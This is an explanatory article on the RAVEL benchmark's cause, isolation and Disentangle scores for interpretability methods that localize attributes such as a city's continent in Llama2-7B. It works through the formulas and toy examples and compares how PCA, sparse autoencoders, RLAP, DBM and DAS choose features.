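# Cause and isolation scores in ranking methods that localize causal variables in language models

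## The benchmark and its two scores

Causal variable localization is a task in interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher writes down a simple account of the steps a network might go through, picks one quantity in that account, and looks for the part of the network's internal state that represents it. For example, the account could be that a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, responds to a prompt about a city by retrieving the city's continent, country, language and so on, and then outputs whichever one the prompt asks for. In this account, "continent of the city" is a causal variable, and changing its value would change the answers to prompts that ask for the continent but not the answers to other prompts.

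Localizing the variable means claiming that some piece of the network's internal state plays the same part in the network as the variable plays in the account. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a criterion for such a claim: changing the variable in the account and changing the piece of the network should have the same effect on the output. A correlation is not enough, because a classifier may be able to predict a city's continent from some numbers inside a model even though the model doesn't use those numbers when it answers.

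Several families of methods produce claims of this kind, but for some years nobody had compared them on equal terms. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset and a pair of scores to compare them. The name stands for "Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models". In its terms, Paris is an entity, continent is an attribute, and Europe is the value of that attribute for Paris.

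### Hidden vectors and shared neurons

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Between layers, a transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden vector at that position. The software blog Made of Bugs describes each layer as taking in this state, doing some computation and updating it. Researchers call the vector that is updated from layer to layer the residual stream. Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each hidden vector has 4,096 coordinates. Here, "neuron" means a single coordinate.

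Localizing the continent is harder than searching a list of 4,096 neurons for the right one, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than coordinates stores the concepts along overlapping directions. Some cases may have simpler causes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both the financial bank and the river bank, perhaps only because the word is the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neurons can be polysemantic even in a model with enough coordinates for all its concepts, if the directions that carry the concepts are rotated relative to the neurons. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

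In a simple example of the rotation case, a model keeps the continent in a quantity *c* (positive for Europe, negative for Asia) and the language in a quantity *l* (positive for French, negative for Japanese), but its two neurons hold *c* − *l* and *c* + *l*. Paris has *c* = 1 and *l* = 2, so its neurons hold (−1, 3). Tokyo has *c* = −1 and *l* = −2, so its neurons hold (1, −3). Copying Tokyo's first neuron into Paris gives (1, 3), which decodes to *c* = 2 and *l* = 1, so the answers are still Europe and French. Copying the second neuron instead gives (−1, −3), which decodes to *c* = −2 and *l* = −1, so both answers flip. Neither copy changes the continent without also changing the language. But a researcher who recovers *c* and *l* from the two neurons, replaces only *c* with Tokyo's value and converts back gets (−3, 1), which decodes to Asia and French.

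A featurizer maps the hidden vector to new coordinates and back. A feature is the set of new coordinates that a researcher replaces to change one attribute. The methods RAVEL compares, including principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, differ in their featurizer and in how they pick the feature.

### Replacing part of Paris with part of Tokyo

Every method is tested the same way. For example, the model has to answer the base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and the source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", supplies the replacement.

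1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden vector at the last token of "Tokyo", at some chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer and take the hidden vector at the last token of "Paris". Llama2-7B cuts the name into "Par" and "is", so this is the vector at "is".
3. Put both vectors through the featurizer. Overwrite the feature's coordinates in the Paris vector with Tokyo's, leave the other coordinates as they were, and convert the result back into an ordinary hidden vector.
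4. Let the model continue from there and read off the next token.

Without the replacement, the model answers "Europe". If it answers "Asia" with the replacement, that is evidence that the feature carries the continent. The next step is to make the same replacement while the model processes "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", that is evidence that the feature carries the continent separately from the language. If it answers "Japanese", that means the replacement transferred more information about Tokyo than its continent.

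This operation is an interchange intervention, one form of activation patching. Mueller and colleagues note that the term "activation patching" also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. Researchers take the value from another prompt because most values they could write into a hidden vector would never occur on real input, and a model's behavior in an impossible state is weak evidence of how it normally works. In the documentation for *pyvene* (2024), the library that RAVEL's code depends on, a single call runs GPT-2 on "The capital of Spain is" with the values of three coordinates at one token taken from "The capital of Italy is".

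Huang and colleagues test replacements only at the last token of the entity, such as the end of "Paris". They describe this restriction as a simplification for baseline results and expect the best methods to use other tokens as well. In Llama2-7B, the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at the end of "Paris" is therefore the same in the base prompt, which asks about the continent, as in "Paris is in the country of". The altered vector is also the same in both. Only the later words determine which fact the model retrieves, except in prompts that put worked examples before the entity, which reveal the question early. This is why one vector can contain the continent, country and language, and why changing one of them alone is hard.

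### The dataset

RAVEL covers five entity types, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. The table's last two columns show the subset that Huang and colleagues kept for Llama2-7B and the model's average accuracy on that subset.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Kept for Llama2-7B (entities, templates) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent | 3,552 | 150 | 800, 90 | 97.1% |
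| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600, 60 | 94.3% |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 | 600, 40 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400, 40 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400, 30 | 96.4% |

The counts vary a little between copies of the dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* repeats the figure of 3,552 cities, but the three city files it describes have 2,041, 970 and 1,126 rows, a total of 4,137.

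Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. A city's timezone makes its country easy to guess but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, but their values look alike because both are numbers. The number of possible values ranges from two for texture (hard and soft) to a separate definition for each of the 986 verbs.

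The benchmark uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt names the entity and calls for one attribute, either in a sentence such as "Paris is in the continent of" or as an unfinished JSON record with the city filled in and the continent blank. An entity prompt mentions the entity without calling for an attribute. Huang and colleagues took these from Wikipedia and use them only as source prompts. ecosyste.ms' *RAVEL* (2024), a copy of the project's code page, shows one complete record. The base prompt is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the source prompt is the fragment "in what is now southern Vancouver". The model would normally continue the source fragment with "Island", but the evaluation ignores that word. The record lists two answers for the base prompt. "Canada" is right if the replaced feature is supposed to carry the country, and "Japan" is right if it is supposed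 to carry something else. Since the Vancouver fragment does not call for a country, a feature that changes "Japan" to "Canada" has moved information about Vancouver, rather than an answer the model was already about to give.

Huang and colleagues first filter the data to facts the model gets right. For each entity type, they rank the entities by the model's accuracy across all templates, rank the templates by its accuracy across all entities, and keep the top of both lists. They filter because they want to explain how a model succeeds, and because it avoids the question of whether different methods have different biases on facts the model gets wrong. Answers usually have to match exactly, but a latitude or longitude counts as correct within 2 of the true value, and the researchers checked open-ended answers such as verb definitions by hand. Because of the filtering, RAVEL is partly a different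 dataset for each model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) reran the filtering for their own version in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, and kept the 500 entities and 90 templates with the best accuracy.

A method could find a feature that works only on its training examples, so RAVEL holds out examples in two ways. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test, with the same templates throughout, so a feature for the continent has to work on cities not used in training or tuning. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same, so the feature has to work with new wordings.

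On most attributes, unfamiliar entities are a much harder test for a linear classifier than unfamiliar wordings. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the hidden vector at layer 7. With familiar entities in new wordings, accuracy was 99% or 100% on every attribute. On unfamiliar entities, it was 96% for a city's continent, 78% for its country, 13% for its longitude and 0% for a verb's past tense. A classifier trained on Paris can memorize its longitude, so success on the Context split could come from a lookup table of known entities. A claim to have found where a model keeps longitude in general therefore needs the Entity split. However, three of the seven interpretability methods that RAVEL compares score slightly higher overall on the Entity split than on the Context split.

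### The formulas

Write *A* for the targeted attribute, *F* for the feature that a method proposes for it, *E* for the base entity and *E′* for the source entity. *A* with the subscript *E* is the value of the attribute for that entity. II(*F*, *x*, *x′*) stands for the model's output on base prompt *x* after an interchange intervention that sets *F* to the value it takes on source prompt *x′*. The cause score is

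$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x, x') = A_{E'}\,\right]$$

where *x* asks for attribute *A* of the base entity. The bracket equals 1 if the output matches the source entity's value and 0 otherwise, and the symbol in front of it takes the average over all test pairs. So the cause score is the share of interventions after which Paris has acquired Tokyo's continent. An output of "Africa" fails just as "Europe" does.

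For the isolation score, which Huang and colleagues abbreviate to "Iso", the base prompt *x\** asks for some other attribute *A\**, and the right output is the one the base entity had all along:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^{*}\neq A}\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x^{*}, x') = A^{*}_{E}\,\right]$$

The sum runs over all the untargeted attributes of the entity type (five for a city), and the fraction in front divides by their number. Each untargeted attribute therefore has the same weight, however many test prompts it has.

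The Disentangle score combines the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\,\right]$$

This is a simple average, since both weights are one half, though Huang and colleagues call it a weighted average. An entity type's score is the mean over its attributes, and a method's overall score is the mean over the five entity types.

Ten made-up interventions illustrate the arithmetic. The target attribute is continent, and the only other attributes are language and country, to keep the table short.

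| Base prompt | Source city | Right answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo | Asia | Asia | 1 |
| Cairo is in the continent of | Toronto | North America | North America | 1 |
| Lima is in the continent of | Berlin | Europe | Europe | 1 |
| Tokyo is in the continent of | Nairobi | Africa | Asia | 0 |
| People in Paris speak | Tokyo | French | French | 1 |
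| People in Cairo speak | Toronto | Arabic | Arabic | 1 |
| People in Lima speak | Berlin | Spanish | Spanish | 1 |
| People in Tokyo speak | Nairobi | Japanese | Swahili | 0 |
| Paris is in the country of | Tokyo | France | Japan | 0 |
| Lima is in the country of | Berlin | Peru | Peru | 1 |

Three of the four continent prompts give the source city's value, so the cause score is 3/4 = 0.75. The language stays unchanged in three of four cases (0.75) and the country in one of two (0.50), so the isolation score is the mean of the two, 0.625. The formula averages within each attribute first; pooling the six prompts would have given 4/6, or about 0.67. The Disentangle score is (0.75 + 0.625)/2 = 0.6875.

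These definitions are still in use. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies both scores to Llama-3.1-8B, with a city's language as the target and its five other attributes as the ones that should not change. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) swaps two of the original names, using "disentangle" for the score on the untargeted attribute and "isolation" for the combination of the two scores. Readers who compare numbers across papers therefore have to check which quantity each word refers to.

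### Attributes that may not come apart

Huang and colleagues warn that a Disentangle score of 1 may not be attainable, so a score of 0.69 may be less than 0.31 below the best possible score. Two attributes may be inseparable in the model itself, in which case no feature can score 1 on both cause and isolation. On Llama2-7B, they found two pairs of city attributes that were hard to separate, country with language and latitude with longitude. Changing one attribute in a pair tended to change the other under all five supervised methods they tried, even though those methods train on different objectives.

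A perfect result in the continent example would mean that, after the replacement, the model places Paris in Asia when the prompt asks for the continent and in France when it asks for the country. Nothing in training rewards the model for keeping these two facts independent, since no real city is in both France and Asia. If the model infers the continent from the country at a later layer, it might have no separate continent feature where the test looks for one. Huang and colleagues treat this kind of failure as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge, but a low score could also mean that the model has a clean feature and the method missed it.

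Comparing methods on the same model helps somewhat. If one method scores 0.80 on an attribute and another scores 0.60 on the same test, a score of 0.80 is possible on that model and the weaker method missed something. Karvonen and colleagues use this reasoning to set a reference point for sparse autoencoders. They trained a combination of two supervised methods directly on both scores and obtained a Disentangle score of 0.87, which they call a skyline. This is still the result of only one search, and the highest possible score could be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.

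## How each method chooses what to replace

The supervised methods behind that 0.87 learn from what happens after a replacement. They swap part of Tokyo's vector into Paris's, compare the model's answer with the right one, and adjust the feature to make the right answer more likely. Other methods in RAVEL's comparison use only the hidden vectors, or the vectors and a list of correct attribute values. The table shows how Huang and colleagues set up all seven methods.

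| Method | Candidate coordinates | What the training uses | What becomes the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA (principal component analysis) | 4,096 directions, ordered by variance | Hidden vectors | Coordinates that help a classifier predict the attribute |
| SAE (sparse autoencoder) | 16,384 learned coordinates | Hidden vectors | Coordinates that help a classifier predict the attribute |
| RLAP (relaxed linear adversarial probe) | Any *k* orthogonal directions | Hidden vectors and attribute values | All *k* directions |
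| DBM (differential binary masking) | The 4,096 neurons | Answers after a replacement, for the targeted attribute | Neurons that a learned mask switches on |
| DAS (distributed alignment search) | Any *k* orthogonal directions | Answers after a replacement, for the targeted attribute | All *k* directions |
| MDBM (multi-task DBM) | The 4,096 neurons | Answers after a replacement, for every attribute | Neurons that a learned mask switches on |
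| MDAS (multi-task DAS) | Any *k* orthogonal directions | Answers after a replacement, for every attribute | All *k* directions |

Each method also has a setting for how many coordinates the feature contains. Huang and colleagues tried several values for each method and kept the one that scored best on the tuning split.

### PCA and sparse autoencoders

PCA finds the direction along which the hidden vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on until it has 4,096 directions. The result is a rotation of the original space. Huang and colleagues first rescale each neuron to have mean 0 and variance 1, and undo this after the replacement.

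These directions are unlabeled, so a second step finds the ones that encode a city's continent. It trains a linear classifier to predict the continent from the rotated coordinates. Training includes an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights, which drives most of the weights to zero. The coordinates whose weights stay above a small threshold become the feature.

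Neither step is closely related to the cause and isolation scores. The direction of greatest variance may not match any single attribute. In the earlier example of two neurons that hold *c* − *l* and *c* + *l*, suppose that the continent *c* and the language *l* vary equally and tend to rise together. The greatest variance is then along *c* + *l*, so PCA returns the original neurons and does not separate the two attributes. If the researcher first rescales the neurons to equal variance, every direction has the same variance and PCA cannot distinguish between them.

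The classifier has a different weakness. It is trained to select coordinates that predict the continent, and a coordinate that carries the country does so very well. Only the penalty on the total number of coordinates discourages this choice during training. Huang and colleagues found that the selected coordinates largely overlapped with the top principal components, regardless of feature size. Features of similar size for two different attributes must therefore have overlapped with each other. For most attributes, the largest feature they tried gave the best Disentangle score.

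A sparse autoencoder replaces the rotation with a small neural network. An encoder turns the hidden vector *h* into a longer list of numbers *f*, and a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *h*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes

$$\sum_h \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2 + \lVert f \rVert_1$$

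The first term measures how badly the network rebuilds the vector, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most entries of *f* at zero. Having four times as many coordinates, with only a few active at once, is meant to give concepts that share neurons a separate coordinate each. The training doesn't use attributes, so Huang and colleagues pick the feature with the same kind of L1 classifier as for PCA.

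RAVEL uses small, specialized SAEs. For each entity type, it samples 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training split, and trains on the hidden vectors at the chosen layer. General-purpose SAEs are trained on far larger and more varied text, so RAVEL's SAE result partly reflects this way of training them.

### What a sparse autoencoder loses

Rotating a vector and rotating it back gives the same vector, up to rounding, but encoding and decoding *h* with an SAE gives *ĥ*, which is only close to *h*. An SAE intervention therefore replaces the feature and also discards *h* − *ĥ*, the part of the Paris vector that the SAE failed to rebuild. If the model depends on that part to produce "French", the isolation score falls even though no language coordinate changed. The cause score can fall as well, because a damaged vector may lead to neither "Europe" nor "Asia". Huang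 and colleagues note that this caveat applies to none of the other methods they compare.

Passing a vector through an SAE can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) took 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could name, and passed each city's vector through an SAE without swapping anything. At layer 1, accuracy with OpenAI's SAE was 95% on two sets of prompts. On the same two sets, accuracy was 56% and 47% with an SAE by Joseph Bloom, 67% and 35% with one SAE from Apollo Research, and 1% and 0% with another from Apollo.

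Reconstruction error is a poor predictor of the damage. On the first set of prompts, the two Apollo SAEs had mean squared errors of 2,245 and 2,130, yet one preserved two thirds of the answers and the other almost none. At layer 5, their errors were slightly larger, yet both preserved more than 80%. The damage seems to depend on whether the model uses the part of the vector that is lost, but squared error weights all parts equally.

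If a researcher added *h* − *ĥ* back after the swap, an intervention that swaps nothing would leave the vector unchanged. But this remainder comes from the Paris vector, so any trace of "Europe" in it would survive the swap and tend to lower the cause score.

Another option is to train the SAE to do less damage. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports training existing SAEs further on 15 million tokens, with an added loss that penalizes changes in the model's output. RAVEL scores rose substantially for ReLU SAEs but fell for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coordinates. SAEs whose whole training targeted the model's output predicted the next word with similar accuracy but scored notably lower on RAVEL. So reconstruction damage explains some of the SAEs' difficulty, but an SAE can preserve the model's predictions well and still mix attributes in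 its coordinates.

### Erasing the attribute

RLAP is the only one of the seven methods that trains on attribute values without also training on replacements. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues designed it, under the name R-LACE, to remove gender from text representations so that no linear classifier could recover it (*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, 2022).

The training is a contest between a classifier *θ*, which tries to predict the continent, and a set of directions *W*, chosen to make the classifier fail. *W* has *k* rows, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. The product *WᵀWh* is the part of *h* that lies along those directions, and (*I* − *WᵀW*)*h* is everything else. RLAP solves

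$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{W}\;\sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top (I - W^\top W)\,h_x,\; A_{E_x}\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the classifier gives the right value a high probability. In each round, the algorithm

1. keeps the directions fixed and adjusts the classifier to predict the continent better from what is left of the vector;
2. keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the directions to make its predictions worse;
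3. corrects the result so that it stays within the permitted set of matrices.

The method is called "relaxed" because the permitted set includes matrices that only partly remove a direction. Optimizing over all-or-nothing removals alone is much harder. Huang and colleagues ran 100 rounds and used the directions from the final removal as the feature. For attributes with many possible values, such as longitude, the classifier only had to predict the first token.

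Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest *k* that makes the classifier fail, to limit damage to the rest of the vector. Huang and colleagues tried *k* of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048. For attributes that a linear classifier predicts well, 32 or 128 usually gave the best Disentangle score.

Erasing a variable is a different goal from replacing it without changing others. A classifier can usually predict the continent from information about the country, so RLAP has to remove much of the country information to erase the continent. Replacing the same directions would then tend to copy Tokyo's country into Paris's representation along with its continent. RLAP also doesn't test whether the model uses these directions, so it removes directions that help the classifier even if they don't affect the model's answer. Replacing those directions doesn't improve the cause score.

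### Masks over neurons

DBM keeps the original neurons and learns which of them to replace. An earlier version, in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), looks for a small share of neurons, such as 1% to 5%, that, when altered, change how a model handles a grammatical rule like subject–verb agreement.

A yes-or-no choice for each neuron would give gradient descent, the standard training procedure, nothing to adjust gradually. DBM therefore starts with a blend. Each neuron has a learnable number, and these numbers form a vector *m*. During training, the vector in the model is

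$$h_{\text{new}} = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big)\circ h_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T)\circ h_{\text{source}}$$

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, *T* is a temperature, and the circle means multiplication neuron by neuron. If σ is 1 for a neuron, it takes Tokyo's value, and if σ is 0, it keeps Paris's. Huang and colleagues lower the temperature from 0.01 to 0.0000001 as training goes on. A neuron with *m* = 0.005 starts at σ(0.5), or about 0.62, a mixture of both cities. At the final temperature the same *m* gives σ(50,000), which is 1 for all practical purposes. The feature consists of the neurons that end up close enough to 1.

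The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{model's answer},\, A_{E'}\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The cross-entropy term favors a high cause score because it falls as the model becomes more confident that Paris is in Asia. This term alone doesn't limit how many neurons are replaced, since replacing the entire vector also transfers the continent. The L1 penalty, whose weight *λ* is about 0.001 in the best runs, is meant to keep the mask small. In the published formula, the penalty pulls *m* toward 0, where σ is one half, and the final cutoff then excludes those neurons.

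A small mask tends to disturb fewer other attributes, but DBM can only choose among whole neurons. In the two-neuron example, it therefore cannot change the continent alone.

### Rotated directions

DAS removes that restriction. Like RLAP, it looks for *k* orthogonal directions *W*, but it trains them by replacing them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}$$

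The first term is the Paris vector without its part along *W*, and the second is Tokyo's part along *W*. The model continues from this vector, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its answer and "Asia". Gradient descent adjusts *W* while the model's weights stay fixed. Since RLAP and DAS choose from the same candidates, a difference between their scores comes from how they train, not from the kind of feature they allow.

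In the two-neuron example, Paris has the vector (−1, 3) and Tokyo has (1, −3). With *k* = 1, *W* is a single direction, set by its angle from the first neuron's axis. The continent lies at 45°, where *W* = (0.71, 0.71). The part of Paris along this direction is (1, 1), and removing it leaves (−2, 2). Adding Tokyo's part, (−1, −1), gives (−3, 1). The table shows four choices of direction.

| Direction replaced | New vector | *c* | *l* | Continent | Language |
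|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (first neuron) | (1, 3) | 2 | 1 | Europe | French |
| 45° (continent direction) | (−3, 1) | −1 | 2 | Asia | French |
| 77° | (−2.24, −2.24) | −2.24 | 0 | Asia | undecided |
| 90° (second neuron) | (−1, −3) | −2 | −1 | Asia | Japanese |

Only the 45° direction changes *c* alone, but DAS would not learn that direction if this were its only training pair. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in "Asia", and *c* is most negative at 77°, where the language has dropped to exactly 0. Tokyo's language helps push Paris toward Asia, and a loss that measures only the cause score does not penalize this. Adding pairs of cities that share a language but are on different continents, such as Madrid and Lima, would move the direction back toward 45°. How far the direction drifts from 45° in real training depends on how often the attributes change together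 in the training pairs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS as an alternative to brute-force search through groups of neurons. They tested it on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesized that the network uses two variables, each representing whether one of the pairs is equal. Replacements along the directions found by DAS had the predicted effect in every case in the training data, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search. So variables along directions that don't align with individual neurons also occur in networks that weren't designed to have them.

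With DAS, the researcher has to choose *k*. Huang and colleagues tried the same four values as for RLAP, and 512 or 2,048 (half of the vector) worked best for most attributes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant called Boundless DAS, which trains a mask over the directions to learn how many to replace, but RAVEL uses the version with a fixed number.

### Adding a loss for isolation

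Huang and colleagues created MDBM and MDAS by adding the missing half of the objective. For each untargeted attribute *A\**, such as language, the model receives a prompt that asks for it, with the same feature replaced, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its answer and the base city's own value. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disentangle}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^{*}\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^{*})$$

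In the two-neuron example, the isolation loss grows as *l* falls from 2 toward 0. If the model's confidence in each answer depends on *c* and *l* in the same way, the best direction for the Paris and Tokyo pair moves from 77° back to about 54°, where *c* is −1.58 and *l* is 1.58. The model then answers "Asia" and "French" with equal confidence. MDBM usually worked better without the L1 penalty, because replacing too many neurons already raises the loss by causing wrong answers to the other prompts.

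Training for both cause and isolation predates RAVEL. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-13B short arithmetic problems containing a variable and looked for the parts of the model that fetch the variable's value. They trained a mask over 1,640 components (attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately). Replacing the right components with their values from a problem with a different number should change the answer, while replacing them with their values from a problem that subtracts instead of adds should leave it unchanged.

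A mask trained only on the cause demand met it in 93% of held-out cases but left the answer alone in only 11% of the cases where it should have. A mask trained on both demands scored 84% and 82%. The first mask selected MLPs in late layers, which Davies and colleagues suggest may write out the finished answer, while the second selected mostly attention heads in the middle layers. So without the isolation demand, the search had probably found where the model stores its final answer, and a high cause score alone would not have revealed the mistake. Mueller and colleagues expand DBM as "desiderata-based masking", after the desiderata, or requirements, that a mask must meet.

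### Whether the contest is fair

MDAS has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on a smooth version of the Disentangle score. Like the score, its loss weights cause and isolation equally and averages isolation over the untargeted attributes. The only difference is that the loss uses the model's confidence, while the score counts right and wrong answers. PCA and SAEs learn their coordinates without attribute values and select among them without intervention results. Intervention results affect these methods only at the end, when Huang and colleagues choose the best of a few penalty settings.

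The methods also have different purposes. An SAE trained once on cities provides the same coordinates for all six city attributes, and it could in principle reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for. MDAS needs a new search for each of RAVEL's 23 attributes, and the researcher must name the attribute, list the others to keep fixed, and supply the right answer for every training replacement. RAVEL's scoring does not reward methods for working without this information. Training with it is also slower per example. An SAE needed about 100 seconds for a pass over 100,000 stored vectors, while DAS with 128 directions took about 50 seconds for 1,000 examples, because each one has to run through Llama2-7B. On this view, a higher score for MDAS mostly confirms that training for a test helps on the test. Huang and colleagues themselves call it unsurprising that more supervision gives higher scores.

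Mueller and colleagues accept the point about DAS and say that its first place is "not surprising". They reply that DAS serves as a skyline for the unsupervised methods, as the score of 0.87 does in SAEBench. Chaudhary and Geiger use DAS the same way on GPT-2 small. In the first seven layers, DAS found directions that separated country from continent with about 95% accuracy, so the model has separate directions for the two facts. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that an SAE whose coordinates spanned those directions could do equally well.

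This reply justifies including DAS and MDAS in the table, but their lead over SAEs still isn't evidence that they are better tools for discovery. It is also unclear why the SAE scored lower in RAVEL. The SAE may have no suitable coordinate, or it may have one that the classifier failed to pick. To address this, later studies select SAE coordinates with a learned mask, so that selection also uses intervention results.

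Some pairs of methods within RAVEL are easier to compare. DBM and DAS train on the same kind of replacement toward the same answer, so the gap between their scores mostly reflects the benefit of using directions that can combine neurons rather than whole neurons. DAS and MDAS choose from the same candidates, but only MDAS trains with the isolation loss. PCA and the SAE use the same selection step on different coordinates, although the SAE also adds reconstruction error.

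## What follows from the definitions alone

Part of the result of any comparison follows from the scoring formulas alone. Interventions that don't separate any of the variables still get a substantial score, and its size depends on how a researcher combines the cause and isolation scores.

### Doing nothing and replacing everything

If an intervention replaces nothing, the model answers every prompt as usual, so the isolation score equals its ordinary accuracy. The cause score counts only the pairs in which both entities already have the same value, such as Paris and Berlin when the target is the continent. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *s* the share of test pairs with the same value for the targeted attribute. Ignoring wrong answers that happen to match the source entity,

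$$\mathrm{Cause} \approx a s, \qquad \mathrm{Iso} \approx a, \qquad \mathrm{Disentangle} \approx \frac{a(1+s)}{2}$$

With random pairs, *s* is about 1/*n* for an attribute with *n* equally common values, and higher if some values are more common. At an accuracy of 0.95, doing nothing would therefore score about 0.48 on verb definitions, at least 0.55 on a city's continent (six values), and at least 0.71 on texture (two values).

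RAVEL's pairs don't seem to be random in this way. For the size of physical objects, which has four possible values, Huang and colleagues report a DBM feature with an isolation score of 0.98 and a cause score of 0.02. If the pairs were random, such a weak intervention would have scored about 0.25 or more on cause. If *s* is close to zero for the other attributes too, an intervention that does nothing gets a Disentangle score of about half the model's accuracy. Llama2-7B's accuracy averages 95.4% over the five entity types, so its score would be about 0.48.

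If replacing the whole vector made the model treat Paris as Tokyo in every respect, the cause score would be close to the model's accuracy, and the isolation score would be close to the rate at which the two cities share their other values. The average would again be about one half. Huang and colleagues measured lower averages, 0.405 on the Entity split and 0.395 on the Context split.

One reason is that a single vector doesn't hold all the model's information about the city. The token "Par" still comes from Paris, and information from the original vector has already reached later words at lower layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a position a partial cut. Their example is a movie review that differs from its source prompt in two words. Replacing the vector at either word moves the model's answer only about half as far as replacing the whole layer.

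Huang and colleagues report full replacement as a baseline but not doing nothing. By the estimate above, doing nothing scores higher than full replacement and also higher than PCA, whose scores were 0.395 and 0.391.

A score near one half can also come from a feature that changes every attribute in some pairs and none in the rest. Suppose a feature carries everything about a city, but is strong enough to change the model's answers in only half of the pairs. The cause and isolation scores are then both about 0.5, although the feature never changes one attribute alone.

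Above one half, the formulas guarantee some separation. Suppose both tests use the same pairs of cities, and the isolation test picks one untargeted attribute at random. The cause test fails on a share 1 − Cause of the pairs and the isolation test on a share 1 − Iso, so both succeed on at least

$$\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso} - 1 \;=\; 2\,\mathrm{Disentangle} - 1$$

of them. At a Disentangle score of 0.5 this minimum is zero. At 0.75 it is half of the pairs, and at the 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues reached it is 74%. A reader can therefore treat 0.5, rather than 0, as the bottom of the scale.

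### Why larger features trade isolation for cause

For the methods that rotate the hidden vector or mask its neurons, a feature with no coordinates changes nothing, and a feature with all 4,096 replaces the whole vector. With an SAE, these two cases give the SAE's reconstructions of the Paris and Tokyo vectors. Each added coordinate copies more of the Tokyo vector into the Paris vector. If the coordinate carries information about the continent, the cause score tends to rise, and if it carries information about the language, the isolation score tends to fall. Most coordinates carry some of both.

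Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the same trade-off for interventions in general. They note that a more powerful intervention may change its target more completely but may also have more harmful side effects. Huang and colleagues tested each method at three feature sizes, from about 1% to about 50% of the coordinates, and found that larger features generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores.

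There are exceptions, because a part of the vector can have a larger effect than the whole. In the earlier two-neuron example, copying only Tokyo's second neuron into Paris changes the continent value *c* to −2. Copying both neurons changes it only to −1, because the first neuron moves *c* back toward Europe. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove more generally that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. This often doesn't show in the cause score, which only records whether the answer is "Asia".

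As a method's feature grows, its cause and isolation scores therefore move along a curve, and a published score is one point on that curve. Huang and colleagues tuned each method for the highest Disentangle score, which in effect meant enlarging the feature as long as the cause score rose by more than the isolation score fell.

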